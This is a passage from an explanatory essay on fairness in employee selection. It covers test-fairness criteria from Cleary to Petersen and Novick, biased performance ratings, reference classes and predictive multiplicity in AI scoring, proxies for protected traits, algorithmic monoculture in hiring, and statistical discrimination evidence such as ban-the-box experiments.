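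Job-specific methods don't remove the dilemma, since work samples and job knowledge tests also show large gaps between groups. Cucina and Hayes note that job knowledge correlates at about 0.50 with mental ability, so an employer that replaces an ability test with a job knowledge test is still partly testing ability. The dilemma is also more severe when the employer's target is skill in a hands-on test, because the ability test is then more useful and the employer loses more by dropping it.

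### Cleary's rule and its rivals

Psychologists began looking for a criterion of test fairness soon after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, proposed one that is still in use and is usually dated to her 1968 journal article. As Cleary (1966) put it in *Test Bias*, an earlier report, a test is biased for a group if predictions from it are consistently wrong for that group's members. People with the same score should go on to perform equally well on average, whichever group they belong to:

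average performance given score r in group A = average performance given score r in group B

Cleary compared Black and white students' admission test scores with their grades at three colleges. At two, she found no significant difference in how the scores predicted the two groups' grades. At the third, Black students got lower grades than their scores predicted, so by her definition the test was slightly biased in their favour.

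Others soon objected that a test can meet this rule and still shut out many capable people. Suppose group B's average test score is 0.8 standard deviations below group A's, its average performance is 0.24 standard deviations below, and test scores correlate 0.3 with performance within each group. These figures are invented but close to the published averages for ability tests. Because 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, one prediction line fits both groups and Cleary's rule holds. If a company selects everyone who scores above A's average, and counts anyone who performs above A's average as successful, it selects 50% of A and 21% of B, although 50% of A and 41% of B would succeed.

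Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the rival rules that followed. If scores and performance follow a bell curve, the example gives these results:

| Rule | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary (1968) | Average performance at the same score | Equal | Equal |
| Thorndike (1971) | Number selected as a share of the number who would succeed | 100% | 52% |
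| Cole (1973) | Share of would-be successes who are selected | 60% | 30% |
| Linn (1973) | Share of those selected who succeed | 60% | 57% |

Cole's rule is the same as equal opportunity, and Linn's is the same as predictive parity. Both rules appeared about four decades before computer scientists took them up. Linn described his rule without recommending it. Robert Thorndike did recommend his, and accepted that a company might need a separate cut-off for each group to meet it. Here, B's cut-off would have to drop by 0.56 standard deviations. A person from B who just passed would then be expected to perform about 0.17 standard deviations worse than one from A who just passed. Defenders of Cleary's rule can reasonably call this unfair to the applicant from A. Thorndike himself wrote that the two kinds of fairness "will always be in conflict".

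In 1971 Richard Darlington showed that three fairness rules agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups perform equally well. Cleary's rule allows a score gap equal to the performance gap divided by the test's validity, which is 0.24 ÷ 0.3 = 0.8 in the example. If validity fell to 0.2, the allowed gap would rise to 1.2, so a less valid test can have a larger gap and still pass. Thorndike's rule allows a score gap of 0.24. The third rule, that people who perform equally well should get equal scores on average, allows only 0.07.

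By 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick had also described what is now called equalised odds, and research on such rules largely stopped soon afterwards. They thought selectors should state how much they value each possible result, including reducing disadvantage, and choose the policy with the highest expected value. Linn wrote that "values are implicit in the models" and that people should discuss them openly. No formula settled which values to adopt, and Cole wrote in 2001 that decades of research had produced no agreed way to tell whether a test was fair.

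Cleary's rule remained in use in research on differential prediction, the study of whether the same score predicts different performance in different groups. For Black Americans, most studies have found that tests predict slightly better performance than supervisors or teachers later record. *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research* (Berry and Zhao, 2015) found this again for ability tests and job performance. Noise in the test can produce this pattern without any prejudice, because a high score is partly luck, and luck is likely to account for more of it when the applicant's group has a lower average.

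In *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, Aguinis and Culpepper dispute the view that any bias in tests favours minorities. Earlier simulations by Aguinis and colleagues suggested that the standard statistical check often misses cases where a score predicts performance more strongly in one group than in another, and can find bias in favour of minorities where none exists. In later data from 176 colleges, the prediction errors varied in direction and size from one college to another. For Hispanic applicants, analyses of ability tests and job performance have reached opposite conclusions depending on the corrections used. A company therefore can't rely on a general finding that tests are fair to everyone and has to check its own scores. Cleary's rule is about judging individuals accurately, but a company can only check whether its scores satisfy the rule by comparing groups.

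### When the record of performance is biased

Thorndike warned that the whole debate had assumed a "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased" measure of performance. Suppose the insurance company employs 100 men and 100 women, and 50 in each group do the job well. Supervisors rate all 50 good men as good but only 35 of the good women, because they mark down 15 who have taken career breaks. No man has taken one. The company trains a model on these ratings, and because résumés show the breaks, the model predicts the ratings perfectly. Among similar applicants, it selects 50% of the men and 35% of the women.

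If the company checks the model against supervisors' ratings, it finds no errors, because the model selects exactly the people whom supervisors would rate as good. The model therefore meets equalised odds, predictive parity and Cleary's rule. But it rejects 30% of the women who are actually good at the job and none of the men who are. Checking later performance would not reveal this if the same supervisors rated it. The adverse impact ratio of 0.70 would at least give the company a reason to investigate, but a company that trusts its ratings would conclude that a smaller share of women than of men are good at the job.

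Biased ratings can also make a fair test look too generous, because a group that supervisors underrate will seem to perform worse than the test predicted. The usual finding that tests overpredict Black employees' performance could therefore reflect the ratings as well as the tests. *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* used objective measures of output for 972 garment workers and found that a common cut-off instead underpredicted the performance of Black applicants. This result comes from a single factory, so it can't overturn the general finding.

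### Are recorded differences real?

Friedler and other computer scientists argue that people who disagree about fairness often start from different assumptions about data. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that records reflect real differences between people in what matters for the task. The other is that groups are essentially equal in what matters, so a recorded gap between them comes from biased observation. In the example, 35% of the women are good at the job under the first assumption and 50% are under the second.

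Under the first assumption, a company can treat people fairly by treating similar records similarly, and equalising group results would be unfair to individuals. Under the second, treating similar records similarly passes on the bias, and equalising results corrects it. Friedler and colleagues conclude that no method can guarantee fairness under both. The two assumptions are extremes, and both would be wrong if 45% of the women were really good at the job. Some people also hold the second as a moral principle, which evidence about ratings can't refute. They think selectors should treat groups as equal because individuals aren't to blame for unequal schooling.

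An employer can compare ratings with counted output, but research of this kind gives mixed results. Of the reviews that McKay and McDaniel discuss, one found a larger racial gap in subjective measures (0.30) than in objective ones (0.12), while another found almost no difference. A third found a much smaller gap when supervisors rated job knowledge (0.15) than when tests measured it (0.55). Ratings therefore don't always exaggerate group differences, and may sometimes understate them.

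Performance ratings seem to depend partly on the rater's race. In *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings*, Kraiger and Ford (1985) found that both white and Black raters gave higher ratings to employees of their own race, although only 14 studies had data on Black raters, compared with 74 on white raters. This does not show which raters were more accurate. In *The existence and nature of racial bias in supervisory ratings*, Stauffer and Buckley (2005) re-examined earlier data and rejected the common belief that supervisors' ratings are free of racial bias. Past ratings can also influence later ones. At a multinational company studied by Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser, managers rated people of colour lower than white employees. Hiding employees' self-ratings from managers did not change the gap, because managers relied on the previous year's ratings.

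The company could test claims handlers' ratings more directly by removing the names from a sample of completed claims, asking experienced handlers from elsewhere to grade them, and comparing the grades with supervisors' ratings for men and women. If the women's work is graded as highly as the men's but their ratings are lower, the company has reason to distrust the ratings. If the blind grades also show a gap, it is probably real for that part of the job, provided managers gave men and women similar claims. Blind grading would still miss how handlers treat customers on the phone, and it can't cover applicants the company never hired.

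### Whether the best qualified deserve the job

People would disagree about what the best performer is owed even if performance could be measured perfectly. On one view, the best-qualified applicant deserves the job, so a manager who hires his nephew instead wrongs that applicant as well as costing the company money. This view fits Robert Guion's 1966 definition, under which discrimination is unfair when people who are equally likely to succeed in a job have unequal chances of getting it.

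On the other view, merit is only whatever serves the employer's purpose. An insurer that wants to pay claims quickly and one that wants to contest them will look for different people, and it seems odd that an applicant could stop deserving a job because the company changed its strategy. Applicants also did little to earn some of the advantages that make them good at the work. Someone who thinks the best applicant deserves the job can answer that the fastest runner deserves the medal, even though someone else invented the race and the runner was born with long legs. But the runner has already won, while a selector only predicts who will do well. When the higher-scoring of two applicants turns out to be the better performer only 64 times in 100, a high score is weak evidence that an applicant deserves the job.

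If merit means only what serves the employer's purpose, an employer can redefine merit by changing the purpose. Darlington suggested in 1971 that selectors decide how much value to place on group membership and then choose the test that best predicts performance adjusted by that amount. A university that wants students to learn from classmates unlike themselves could count such an adjustment as part of merit. But an insurer whose customers prefer white claims handlers could make a similar argument for counting whiteness as merit. People who deny that the best candidate deserves the job therefore need another reason to forbid the insurer's policy, such as a right not to suffer discrimination. They also can't defend individualised evaluation by saying that the top scorer is owed the job, but they can say that it produces better work, which an employer or a legislature may weigh against other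 aims.

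## Whether an AI score judges a person as an individual

An AI model uses data about other people to predict how an applicant will perform, so individualised evaluation differs less from judging by group than it appears to. One appeal of individualised evaluation is that it seems to judge each applicant as a person, whereas a group criterion seems to treat applicants as members of a race or sex. This appeal does not depend on how well the selected people go on to perform.

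### From an application to a score

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes prediction models that the software company pymetrics built for employers from the results of online games. Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 people who already did the job from those of random people in its database. The model gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the standard cut-off was 0.5. A high score therefore meant that an applicant played like the client's current staff. That is evidence of merit only if the client chose good employees as examples and if the way they play is related to the way they work.

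A language model can score applicants without any records from the employer. Its developer trains it first to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and then to give answers that people rate highly. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, compare CVs with job descriptions on seven criteria, including required skills, seniority and education. Each model picked a level for each criterion, and a formula combined the levels into a score from 0 to 100. If a model puts eight years of claims work at the top level for experience, that is because of how other people have written about careers and competence.

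A language model's scores have no fixed meaning. For *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), researchers asked Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 to rank freelancers by their probability of getting hired for a project. A language model can answer without data on how often similar freelancers got hired. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compared several models' scores with their own yes-or-no shortlisting decisions. The score that best separated yes from no ranged from 53 to 73 depending on the model, so a score of 60 could mean a yes from one model and a no from another.

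### Why one person has no single probability

Suppose the insurance company wants to know how likely Maria is to do well as a claims handler. She is a former nurse who took two years off work. The company has records of 400 past employees (the figures are invented).

| Background | Employees | Did well |
|---|---|---|
| Former nurses without a career gap | 100 | 80 |
| Former nurses with a gap | 100 | 60 |
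| Others without a gap | 100 | 60 |
| Others with a gap | 100 | 40 |

Maria's probability of doing well is 70% if the company compares her with former nurses, 50% with people who have had a gap, and 60% with former nurses who have had a gap. All three figures describe the records correctly. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) quotes Hans Reichenbach as saying that one event can belong to many classes "from which different probabilities will result".

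The 60% figure uses more information about Maria, but more information also means fewer people to compare her with. She speaks Polish, once ran a ward and lives an hour from the office, and adding each of these details shrinks the comparison group further. With 100 people in the group, chance alone makes a figure of 60% uncertain by about 10 points either way, and with ten people, by about 30 points. Eventually Maria is the only person left, and then there is at most one outcome to observe, as *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out. If the company hires her, she will either do well or not, and neither result will show whether her probability of doing well was 50% or 70%.

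Machine learning models avoid tiny classes by also learning from people who are similar but not identical. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) argues that the prediction depends on what the modeller counts as similar, which is a more general form of the same problem. Deciding who counts as similar can also be a moral matter. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) describes a woman who used the race of a club's attendants to infer the role of a man there named Franklin.

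*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because people can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the sets they care about. This is a sensible way to use predictions, but it strengthens the case for group criteria. If a score of 60% can only be right or wrong about a set of people, someone has to decide which sets to check, and women or Black applicants are obvious choices.

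### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can be equally accurate on the records above and still disagree about whom to select, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. One model uses only nursing experience and selects the 200 former nurses. Another uses only gaps and selects the 200 people without a gap. Each selects 140 people who do well and 60 who do not, but they disagree about half of the 400 people, including everyone with Maria's background. If most people with gaps are women, the second model also selects far fewer women.

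Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. Both models used the same method and the same kinds of information, but one learned from a single past year and the other from two. In pairs of one admitted and one rejected applicant from a later round, the models ranked the admitted applicant higher 81% and 82% of the time. Each model also sorted applicants into ten bands. The two models put 73% of applicants in different bands, and about one in five applicants at least three bands apart. Their scores differed most for applicants in the middle, where decisions are hardest.

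Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. When the models disagreed, applicants' admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher if officers saw the higher score, up from about 4%. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with an effect of about one point, a quarter of these applicants' usual admission rate. The officers had the whole file and did not use the score as a cut-off. If an employer automatically rejects everyone below a cut-off, nobody can correct for such disagreements.

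An organisation's choice of model may affect decisions about some groups more than others. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), an early formal account, examined models of violent reoffending whose accuracy was within 1% of the best available. It found that 72.9% of African Americans received conflicting predictions from at least two of these models, compared with 37.2% of white people. In experiments with artificial data, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found more disagreement about unusual people close to the cut-off and about minority groups. However, counting everyone about whom any two models disagree gives a worst case. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that many equally good models can agree about most people.

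Outcome records can sometimes resolve a disagreement between two models. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) examines a procedure by Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert that updates two models until they nearly agree, without making either less accurate. In the example, one model predicts that former nurses with gaps have a 70% chance of doing well, and the other predicts 50%. The records show that 60% did well, so the procedure moves both models to 60%. But if the company has always rejected such people, it has no outcomes to use. The 60% is also only the success rate of a narrower class, not Maria's own probability.

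Language models also disagree with one another. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models gave different final judgements on 39% of résumés. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that evaluators agreed strongly on which candidates were better but differed greatly in strictness. About one candidate in ten changed tier when an evaluator's own judgement decided the tiers.

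A language model can also give the same person different scores on different runs. Ul Haq and colleagues scored the same CVs seven times and compared each run's top five with the top five by average score. A typical run left out 18% of the candidates with the top five averages when using GPT-6.1 Sol and 30% when using GPT-6 Luna, partly because of ties. If a company scores each CV only once, chance therefore partly determines who is selected near the cut-off. Averaging several runs can reduce this noise, but another model may still produce a different average.

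### Information about groups that remains in the data

Employers often remove race and sex from the data to try to prevent judgement by group, but other features can act as proxies that carry the same information. Suppose half the applicants are women, and women are twice as likely as men to have a career gap, eight times as likely to have a nursing degree and three times as likely to play softball. If these features are unrelated within each sex, the odds that a résumé without a name but with all three features belongs to a woman are 2 × 8 × 3 = 48 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

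A model can use this information without inferring anyone's sex. The earlier model trained on biased supervisors' ratings rejected capable women only because their résumés showed career breaks.

Removing an ethnicity label may also leave a stronger signal of ethnicity in place. Ul Haq and colleagues tested JEV, a small model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. Stating that an applicant was Asian rather than white made no detectable difference to the score, but an Asian name lowered it by 0.11 points out of 100 compared with a white name. The effect is tiny, but an employer that deleted the ethnicity field and kept the names would not have removed it.

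Pymetrics's games did not mention race, and the company tried to remove bias from each model. Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data. Combining all positions hid this, because the overall ratio was 0.90. The results suggest that how people played the games correlated somewhat with race. They do not establish that the models were unfair, because the researchers did not measure whether the games predict job performance.

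Even complete data on a model's decisions can't always show whether the model relies on a protected trait. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone in the data, although gender influenced one and the other relied on income and tax history. Neither comparing groups nor checking the predictions person by person would distinguish the two models.

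### The claim to be treated as an individual

Hinsch's *Differences That Make a Difference* describes a well-qualified, ambitious woman whose employer hesitates to promote her because women more often leave careers for family reasons, though she has never considered doing so. The natural objection is that the employer should treat her as an individual, and American law on job discrimination also protects "any individual". Treating her as an individual must still allow some generalising, since even a glowing reference matters only because people with glowing references tend to do well.

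The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended generalisation in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). A town worried about dangerous dogs could ban pit bulls or test every dog's temperament. The test also generalises, even though it examines each dog, because it assumes that dogs that growl at a tester are more likely to bite. On this view, an individual assessment uses narrower generalisations, which must be accurate enough to justify their use. A well-tested AI score can meet this standard, but so might a sound generalisation about women. Someone who objects to all judgement by sex therefore needs a further reason.

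The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen interprets the claim as a duty to use all the relevant information that is reasonably available. Hinsch's employer fails this duty because it could have asked the woman about her plans. AI evaluation has an advantage here because it can use the whole file, although it can still miss something that a phone call would reveal. But group membership can also be relevant, as when the same test score predicts better performance in one group than in another. The duty therefore supports gathering more detail about each person but does not support ignoring race or sex.

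*Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (Eidelson 2020) distinguishes two meanings of treating people as individuals. One is to make detailed, case-by-case decisions, as the town does when it tests each dog. The other is to respect that people have wills of their own and partly shape their lives. An evaluator who respects this gives reasonable weight to evidence of the choices a person has made, if it is relevant and reasonably available, and leaves room for the person to choose differently in future. Eidelson's example of failing to do this is an employer who rejects a job applicant for a criminal record despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation.

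Eidelson holds that evaluators can use statistics and still treat people as individuals, a position already taken in *Treating People as Individuals* (Eidelson, 2013). In the later article, Eidelson argues that an inference from race fails to respect someone's individuality only when it crowds out evidence of their own choices. Ignoring race can also fail to respect individuality. If racial bias has distorted an applicant's school record, correcting for it gives a truer picture of what the applicant has done. Eidelson allows that racial distinctions may still be disrespectful because of what people take them to mean, as a rude gesture is.

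AI evaluation can easily satisfy the first of Eidelson's meanings and fail the second. Processing speed in a game is little evidence of what someone has chosen to do with their life. An employer that rejects people on a game score without reading their résumés disregards their choices, even if the score predicts well. A language model that processes the whole application can take account of retraining or years spent caring for a parent. Whether it gives them reasonable weight depends on the model and its instructions, even when the input is long and detailed.

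### Binns's argument that the conflict is only apparent

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) imagines an employer that adjusts a hiring model because the model favours men. A man is then denied an interview and points to women with very similar qualifications who got one. Many computer scientists would say the employer has given up some individual fairness to get group fairness, but Binns thinks this misdescribes the dispute.

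Like Fleisher, Binns points out that somebody has to decide which similarities count. If two applicants have the same exam mark but one took the exam in a second language, a college may reasonably consider the second-language applicant better qualified. A measure of similarity can therefore already account for undeserved disadvantage, the concern that usually motivates group criteria.

Binns argues that an individually fair model still generalises, contrary to the view that individual fairness is special because it judges each case on its own. The model gives everyone with the same features the same result, based on what happened to earlier people with those features, so it works like a group criterion with very small groups. To judge a case entirely on its own, a decision-maker would have to consider facts and reasons that nobody had listed in advance. Binns suggests that people who want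 this should reconsider using machine learning for such decisions.

Binns traces the apparent conflict between individual and group fairness to unstated assumptions about why groups differ. In the college example, each assumption supports one individual measure and one group measure.

| Assumed cause of the gap in scores | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare applicants on their actual scores | Equal calibration |
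| Unjust social structures | Compare scores after adjusting for group, for example by adding 100 SAT points | Statistical parity |

The individual and group measures in each row are compatible. A conflict appears when someone combines the individual measure from one row with the group measure from the other. On this account, the man who lost the interview is in effect denying that the gap between men and women is unjust. Binns admits that it is hard to agree on what causes such a gap, and that people may question an organisation's right to decide the matter.

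The argument is less convincing when places are scarce. In the earlier example of 300 places for 600 qualified applicants, choosing equal numbers from groups A and B gave qualified applicants from B twice the chance of those from A, while a lottery gave all 600 the same chance but gave B only a third of the places. Even if everyone agreed that worse schools had unjustly left B with fewer qualified applicants, and that all 600 could do the work equally well, statistical parity would still conflict with equal chances for the qualified. The worse schools reduced the number of qualified applicants from B, but they did not cause the college to misjudge those who are qualified.

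Binns could answer that qualified applicants from B overcame more, so they are not similar to those from A. This may be true on average, but adjusting for group also benefits a surgeon's daughter in B who went to an excellent school. Her place might otherwise have gone to the son of an unemployed miner in A, who can accept the college's beliefs about both groups and still have a complaint. Adjusting for each person's own disadvantages would answer his complaint, but it would not generally equalise the groups' selection rates. Binns is right that arguments about fairness measures often conceal disagreements about causes, but agreeing on the causes does not settle how to divide too few places among people who all have good claims.

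### When many employers use the same evaluator

An applicant whom one recruiter misjudges can usually apply elsewhere, but this helps less if the next employer uses the same evaluator. Bommasani and colleagues studied about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics scored between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got a negative recommendation every time. At the average rejection rate of 42%, independent decisions would reject only about 3% of them all four times. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected every time, again more than chance predicts. Because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, one bad session could count against someone for most of a year.

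The models differed, and each of the 939 applicants got a positive recommendation from at least 52 of the 495 models. But nobody applies for every job, and in a simulation where people applied more widely within related positions, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

These results do not show that the rejections were mistakes, because accurate evaluators would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and found that applicants were repeatedly rejected no more often than expected by chance. But the experimenters had made the applications equally appealing, so employers had few differences in merit to agree about.

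In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a shared evaluator keeps more people out of work. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether the firms use one ranking or 90. With a shared ranking, the runner-up at one firm moves to the top of the list at the next. But they accept that a shared evaluator may exclude different people, and that several independent evaluators can be more accurate together than one. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in five. If their mistakes are independent, all five reject only about one good applicant in 3,000, but if they share an evaluator, they all reject one in five. Combining many models into a single evaluator could recover the lost accuracy, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical.

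Their point about the number of jobs works best when firms go down a ranking until they have filled every place. With a fixed cut-off like the one at pymetrics, someone who falls below it at every firm may never reach a human recruiter. Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, has argued that such people could reasonably reject the system, because employers could cheaply add some randomness to their screening. Hedden and Raghavan reply that human consideration is worth little to people who don't get the job, and that fairness may require giving jobs to those with the strongest claims. The strength of this reply depends on the evidence that the score identifies those people.

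Language models may spread the same problem to employers that don't share a vendor. Botelho's short workshop memo, *How do AI-assisted human capital evaluations reshape opportunity?*, predicts that evaluators who rely on similar models will all pass over the less obvious candidate, and that merit will come to mean whatever the tool scores highly. Random variation between runs works against this, since an applicant who just misses one shortlist may make the next one by luck.

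An employer can't detect repeated rejection by checking its own scores or by comparing groups. Ten employers could each have accurate scores and an adverse impact ratio above 0.8 and still all reject the same person. Detecting this requires tracking applicants across employers, which Bommasani and colleagues could do because a single vendor held the records.

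## When better information about individuals narrows a group gap and when it widens it

An employer that replaces a quick look at résumés with a long AI interview learns more about every applicant. This can narrow the gaps between groups, leave them unchanged or widen them, depending on what caused the gaps and whether the employer was already judging people partly by their group. People who favour individualised evaluation often expect the gaps to narrow, because an employer that knows a person well has less reason to rely on stereotypes.

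### How employers judge people they know little about

Economists speak of statistical discrimination when an employer uses a group's average to estimate something it can't observe about an individual. Edmund Phelps published the standard model in 1972, and Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain revised it in 1977. In the model, an applicant's score equals their true quality plus random noise. The reliability of the score, r, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. An employer that knows a person's score and group then makes this estimate:

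expected quality = r × score + (1 − r) × group average

The employer moves each score part of the way back towards its group's average because an unusually high score is probably partly luck. Suppose the insurance company's test has a reliability of 0.6, and an applicant from group A and one from group B both score 80. If the average is 60 in A and 50 in B, the company expects a quality of 72 from the applicant in A and 68 from the one in B. With a reliability of 0.9, it would expect 78 and 77. The weight on the group average falls from 40% to 10%, and the difference in expected quality falls from four points to one. If the score were perfectly reliable, group membership would not affect the estimate.

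If the company knows the true averages, these estimates are right on average for each group and so satisfy Cleary's rule. The applicant from B still loses four points because of how other people in B perform, much as Hinsch's ambitious woman loses a promotion because other women leave. In United States law, using race or sex this way is disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected trait.

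Aigner and Cain pointed out that if two groups are equally good on average, noisier scores for one group do not lower its average expected quality. Estimates that are too low balance those that are too high, so an employer that paid everyone their expected quality would pay both groups the same on average. But a company that hires only from the top rejects applicants who look average, and unreliable scores make more people look average.

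### Why the cause of the gap matters

In each row of the table below, a company selects 10% of group A, both before and after its information improves. True quality follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups.

| Cause of the gap | B's selection rate at first | What improves | B's selection rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality is equal, but scores understate B by half a standard deviation | 3.7% | The company removes the bias | 10% |
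| Quality is equal, but scores are less reliable for B (0.5, against 0.8 for A) | 5.25% | Scores become equally reliable | 10% |
| B's true quality is half a standard deviation lower, and the company ignores group membership | 5.1% | Reliability rises from 0.5 to 1 | 3.7% |
| B's true quality is half a standard deviation lower, and the company uses group averages | 2.3% | Reliability rises from 0.5 to 1 | 3.7% |

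The company has to set its cut-off 1.28 standard deviations above A's average score to select 10% of A. If the scores are half a standard deviation too low for everyone in B, an applicant from B has to be 1.78 standard deviations above B's average to pass, and only 3.7% of them are. Removing the bias gives both groups the same selection rate. A longer test with the same slanted questions would be more precise, but it would not close the gap because B's scores would still be too low.

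Unequal reliability, which could arise if speech recognition software made more mistakes with one group's accent, has a less obvious effect. Here the company selects on expected quality, which varies less than true quality because the formula pulls every estimate towards the average. The standard deviation of expected quality is the square root of r, or 0.89 in A and 0.71 in B. The cut-off that selects 10% of A is 1.28 × 0.89 = 1.15. In B, the same cut-off is 1.15 ÷ 0.71 = 1.62 standard deviations above the average, and only 5.25% of B's applicants exceed it. The best applicants in B lose most. Someone whose true quality is two standard deviations above average has an 87% chance of selection in A but only a 38% chance in B.

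This effect reverses when the company is less selective. If it rejected only the lowest 10% of A, it would reject 5.25% of B, because few people in B would look bad enough. The effect also reverses if the company ranks people on raw scores and ignores the difference in reliability. Noise would then push more of B's scores to both extremes, and the company would select about 15.5% of B. But at the cut-off, an applicant in B would have an expected true quality of 0.72, compared with 1.15 for one in A.

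When true quality differs and the company ignores group membership, noise hides part of the difference. With a reliability of 0.5, noise raises the standard deviation of scores in each group to 1.41, so a difference in quality of 0.5 is only 0.35 standard deviations of the score. The cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above A's average and therefore 1.63 above B's, and 5.1% of B's applicants reach it. With perfect scores, the difference is the full 0.5 standard deviations, and B's rate falls to 3.7%. Better information therefore widens the gap between the groups, moving it towards the perfect scorer's gap.

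But if the company had been using group averages, better information would raise B's rate from 2.3% to the same 3.7%, because able people in B could now show they are better than the company would otherwise assume. Two companies could therefore adopt the same AI evaluator for the same applicants, and the gap could narrow at one and widen at the other.

A company that ignores group membership would also see the same figures if B were just as good as A and the scores were biased by that amount. The company can't tell from selection rates whether the difference is real, the same problem it had with its supervisors' ratings.

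### A personality test in 1,363 shops

Employers rarely know which of these situations they are in, but researchers can observe what happens when the information changes. In *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2004), Autor and Scarborough studied an American retail chain that added a computer-scored personality test to its hiring between June 1999 and June 2000. Until then, store managers had relied on a short paper form and an interview. The 100-question test measured traits such as conscientiousness, and managers saw a green, yellow or red code for each applicant. Red marked the lowest quarter of scores, and fewer than 1% of the people hired had a red code. Because the 1,363 stores got the test at different times, Autor and Scarborough could compare stores that already used it with stores that did not.

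Minority applicants scored significantly lower on the test than white applicants, yet the racial mix of hires did not change. Employees hired with the test stayed 10% to 12% longer, and the gain was large among both minority and white employees.

Autor and Scarborough explain this by what managers believed before they had the test. If the scores had lowered managers' opinion of Black applicants, managers would have hired fewer of them and chosen only the strongest. White employees stayed longer on average, and that gap would then have narrowed. But Black hiring did not fall, and the gap did not narrow. Autor and Scarborough conclude that a test's effect on minority hiring depends mainly on how biased it is compared with the interviews it supplements. Earlier studies had compared testing with a hypothetical employer that ignored group differences, which is the case in which better information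 widens a gap.

An unchanged mix shows only that the test was about as favourable to minority applicants as the managers' judgement was. Both could have been equally biased, although a simulation based on the chain's data led Autor and Scarborough to think that neither was. They measured productivity by how long employees stayed, which depends partly on how managers treat them. Half of employees left within 99 days. Managers also made the final decision, so the study can't show what would have happened if the chain had hired on the score alone. Scarborough was affiliated with the company that supplied the test, but the agreement giving the researchers its data placed no restriction on their conclusions other than accuracy.

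### Taking information away

Criminal records offer a more direct test of statistical discrimination, because an employer can either check for a record or guess. Autor and Scarborough cite a 2006 study by Holzer, Raphael and Stoll, which found that employers who check criminal records are more likely to hire minority workers than those who do not. But employers who run checks may differ from other employers in many other ways.

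Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants for a job have a criminal record. An employer that asks about records will learn that a particular Black applicant has none. An employer that can't ask, and guesses from race, will treat him as having a 30% chance of a record and a white applicant with no record as having a 10% chance. Hiding the information hurts both applicants, but it hurts the Black applicant more.

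In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) tested the effect of "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking about criminal history on application forms. They sent employers about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men before and after New Jersey and New York City adopted these policies, randomly varying whether the name suggested a Black or a white man and whether he had a record. According to the University of Michigan's *Starr and Agan find that ‘ban the box’ laws may increase employment discrimination*, employers that asked about records called white applicants slightly more often than otherwise identical Black applicants. This gap grew more than fourfold after employers removed the question.

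Agan and Starr assigned records without regard to race, so removing the question could not have widened the gap if employers had ignored the names. The result is consistent with employers relying on group averages when they know less about an applicant. It supports the hope that detailed information protects individuals from stereotypes, at least when selectors can infer race and are willing to use it.

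The experiment does not show that employers guessed correctly. They may have overestimated how many Black applicants had records, whereas the model assumes accurate estimates. Agan and Starr call the policy counterproductive for reducing racial disparity in employment, but their experiment measured callbacks, and studies of employment disagree with one another. The Washington Examiner's *Study* reports that Jennifer Doleac found Black and Hispanic men without college degrees less likely to be employed after such policies took effect. It also reports that Shoag and Veuger found gains for low-skilled Black workers and probable losses for women. Women are less likely to have criminal records, so they lose an advantage as a group when application forms don't ask about convictions.

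### Applicants whom employers know least about

Scores may also be less reliable for a group because the company has rarely hired from it. If the company always interviews the applicants with the highest predicted success, it never collects the outcomes that would improve its predictions about unfamiliar kinds of applicant.

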